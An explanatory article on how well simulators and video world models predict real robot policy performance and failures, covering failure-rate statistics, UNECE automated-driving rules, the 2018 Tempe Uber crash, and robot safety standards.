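In the invented example, the MMRV is 0 for success and 0.085 for contacts, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. The contact value is small only because all the contact rates are low, and the most dangerous policy still ranks as the safest in simulation. A low MMRV is therefore weak evidence that a simulator ranks policies correctly by safety.

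Later projects rebuild scenes in more detail. *WorldComposer* (2026) compared four policies in generated variations of real scenes. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared its simulated results with existing records of real runs. The correlations for opening and closing objects were less certain than for picking them up, because fewer real runs were available. *X2Real* (2026) copied a real test booth, including its lamps, and ran a single policy on a range of tasks. Its correlation therefore shows how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard, but doesn't show whether it can predict which policy is better.

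### Learned video simulators

Rebuilding scenes by hand is slow, and liquids and soft objects are difficult to simulate. A video world model is a neural network that replaces the physics engine. It generates the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's next movements, and the policy reacts to them as if they came from real cameras.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a simulator made by adapting the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras. The researchers used it to compare eight policies on five tabletop tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and people judged whether each eight-second video showed a success. The simulator ranked the policies accurately by success rate, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were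 lower.

The team also edited unfamiliar backgrounds and objects into the starting images, then rebuilt those scenes on real tables. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to grasp would reduce performance most, followed by a new background. The correlation across the kinds of change was 0.86. The project included more than 1,600 real trials in total.

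The same team used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it didn't first remove a pair of scissors. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways. Video simulation can reveal real hazards before anyone is at risk. But Choromanski and colleagues give only examples, with no rate of safety violations. Because they chose cases where the simulator had predicted unsafe behaviour, the tests don't show how many hazards it missed.

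Projects in 2026 report still higher correlations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gave its video model each policy's sequence of actions and used GPT-5 to judge the videos. The policies did not have to react to the generated images, which makes prediction easier than in a full simulation. *ProWorld* (2026) lets the policy react to the generated images, and also predicts the robot's joint positions.

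| Source | Comparison | Correlation in success |
|---|---|---|
| *WorldComposer* | 4 policies, 3 tasks | 0.91 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | 752 real picking tasks | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | 1 policy, general manipulation tasks | 0.96 |
| *X2Real* | 1 policy, all tasks | 0.74 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.983 |
| *ProWorld* | 3 policies, 4 tasks | 0.95 |

All these figures measure task success. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) describes the correlation coefficient and the MMRV of success rates as the metrics existing studies use. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a simulator should also preserve a policy's "risk profile", but its central measure is still the correlation between simulated and real success rates.

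### Do video simulators predict how a robot fails?

A video simulator can make a policy look better than it is by showing a success where the robot would fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested this on 231 failures kept out of training. A published model, Cosmos Policy, rated 71.4 per cent of them as likely successes, and its generated videos showed a success in 58.0 per cent. Further training lowered the share rated as likely successes to 28.1 per cent, but the share shown as successes fell only to 45.0 per cent. *ProWorld* also reports fewer false successes after training on simulated failures.

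*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether seven video simulators reproduce the way policies fail. In the main tests, a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot stood in for reality. Five policies each attempted 20 tasks, 50 times per task. The researchers compared success rates and the stage at which failed attempts went wrong, such as grasping an object or putting it down.

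The best video simulator had a correlation of 0.597 for success but only 0.052 for the stage of failure. Running the conventional simulator twice gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903, so chance can't explain the low figures. In one task, 66 per cent of a policy's attempts failed while grasping a small block and 16 per cent while placing one. In one of the video simulators, these figures were 6 and 46 per cent, which would lead engineers to work on the wrong skill.

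The success correlations are also much lower than those in the table above. Part of the reason may be that Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each task and then averaged the results. If researchers pool easy and hard tasks, a simulator can get a high correlation just by producing higher success rates on the easy tasks.

The video simulators did worst at predicting the effect of small changes to a scene. The researchers selected 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy succeeded much less often in one scene than in the other. The seven simulators underestimated this difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. For example, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced one policy's success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four simulators predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

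These were failures to complete a task, not safety violations, and the study covered a limited set of policies and scenes. But collisions often depend on small changes of this kind, so the results are a reason not to rely on a video simulator to show that a policy is robust.

### What can a count of failures show?

If a policy's true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can be 95 per cent confident that p is below the value for which this probability is 0.05:

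p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

No failures in 300 trials means a failure rate of at most about 1 per cent. At six minutes per trial, as with LoCoBot, 300 trials take 30 hours, and establishing a limit of 0.1 per cent would take about 300 hours. A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

Few studies compare rates of safety violations because doing so reliably takes so many trials. If the Veo project had divided 1,600 real trials equally among its eight policies, each would have had 200. A policy that collides in 1 per cent of trials would then be expected to collide twice, and one that collides in 2 per cent would be expected to collide four times. That difference is too small to rank them. Engineers would need about 2,300 trials of each policy to distinguish the two reliably.

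The trials must also be independent. Suppose engineers run the robot 30 times in each of ten rooms without a failure, but whether it fails depends entirely on the room. They then have ten independent results instead of 300, and can conclude only that it fails in fewer than about 26 per cent of rooms.

As with a certificate, the limit applies only to conditions similar to those tested. More trials in the same laboratory can't show how the robot will handle hazards that don't occur there.

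### Searching for rare failures in simulation

A search in simulation can find failures that random testing would almost never reach. Suppose the robot hits the table only when the floor is unusually slippery and the brakes are unusually slow. If each condition occurs independently in 1 per cent of crossings, both occur in one crossing in 10,000, so 300 random trials have only a 3 per cent chance of including a collision. A search algorithm can start from an ordinary crossing, vary the friction and the braking delay, and keep each change that makes the robot stop closer to the table. Because the clearance shrinks gradually as conditions worsen, the search can move towards the failure step by step.

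Zhang and colleagues found their 60 pairs of scenes by moving, turning or resizing one object in small steps, running the policy ten times at each step, and keeping neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. Success rates over ten runs can easily differ by that much by chance, so they measured the rates again with new random starting points before using the pairs.

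A search shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. To estimate that, engineers need data from real homes on how common the conditions are. If the robot hits the table in 40 per cent of simulated crossings with a slippery floor and slow brakes, and these conditions occur together in one real crossing in 10,000, the estimated rate is one collision in 25,000 crossings.

Engineers also need to try to reproduce each failure on hardware, because a search for failures picks out simulator errors just as training does. An error in the contact model that throws the robot sideways looks like a dangerous flaw in the policy. In one of the Veo videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Retraining the policy to avoid a failure that can't happen may make it slower or worse at real tasks. When a failure is real, a hardware test also shows how severe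 it is. Engineers can test dangerous cases at low speed with props, such as a foam hand.

Engineers also need to test some cases that appear safe in simulation, especially ones close to a known failure, because reproducing the failures a search found does not reveal the ones it missed. The bottle example shows how wrong a video simulator can be in such cases.

### Staged testing of automated vehicles

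Automated driving has the most developed rules for combining evidence from different stages. Road tests alone can't provide enough evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fatal crashes happen less than once per 100 million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without a fatal crash. That would take a hundred cars almost seven years, driving day and night at 50 kilometres per hour, and after a major software change the earlier distance might no longer count.

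On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-rules forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving reports in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer must combine several kinds of evidence. Each covers a weakness in the others:

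- Simulation covers many traffic situations, including ones too dangerous to stage.
- Track tests show how the real vehicle brakes, steers and senses in situations that engineers control.
- Road tests expose it to ordinary traffic that nobody has scripted.
- An audit of the manufacturer's safety management system examines how the company finds hazards and responds to them.
- Monitoring in service looks for problems that all the earlier stages missed.

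The manufacturer brings this evidence together in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to be sold. The law firm notes that the draft rules set no single performance threshold. This avoids relying on one number, such as a success rate, that could hide rare but serious failures, but it makes the result depend heavily on how well the assessors can judge the argument.

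An amendment to the rules proposed in June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would also require manufacturers to document what each set of simulation tools covers and its limits. For the furnished room, manufacturers might document that engineers had checked the simulated brakes on floors with a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.6, but had never checked how the simulated camera responds to glass. An assessor could then reject simulated evidence about glass doors, however many crossings it included.

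How to judge a simulator's credibility in practice is less settled. Draft guidance on the rules, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, includes a framework for doing this but adds no legal duties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the drafters expected to restructure and refine the text for a meeting in September 2026. Regulators are also considering virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones in other vehicle rules. For those rules, GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues.

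In late 2026 the rules are adopted but not yet in force. They exist in two versions with the same content, under two international agreements. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UNECE official who expects entry into force in January 2027. Countries that apply this regulation will accept vehicles approved in another such country without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement but voted on the other version, a global technical regulation, which countries must write into their own law.

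The FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, welcomed the rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they are a beginning rather than the "definitive validation" of the technology. Nobody yet has evidence of how well a safety case under these rules predicts harm on the road.

### The Tempe collision

A design that leaves out a hazard can lead to a fatal crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in 2019.

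The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 70 kilometres per hour, the car was roughly 100 metres away, and hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 metres. But the system was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as one. It classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path.

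The system finally recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had also programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. The company relied on the safety driver to step in, but she was looking at her phone. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

The sensors worked, so simulating them more accurately would not have revealed the problem. Running more simulated trips would not have revealed it either if every pedestrian used a crosswalk. Engineers could have found it by simulating people who cross elsewhere, but only if someone had thought to include them. An audit of how a company looks for hazards can therefore catch omissions that more test runs can't. The crash also shows that a human supervisor is an unreliable last safeguard in road tests, because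 people stop paying attention when a system rarely needs them.

### Rules for other robots

ISO 10218, an international standard revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. It requires a risk assessment and a check that the robot's protective functions work. It also covers how hard a robot may press against a person, which engineers can measure on the installed machine. ISO 13482 covers the hazards of personal care robots. Neither standard sets a minimum correlation between simulation and hardware results, or a number of trials that a learned policy must pass.

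The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and applying from January 2027, deals more directly with learning. Manufacturers must assess hazards that could foreseeably arise as a machine's behaviour evolves after sale. An independent body must also assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, which would include a shield that keeps training in a customer's home.
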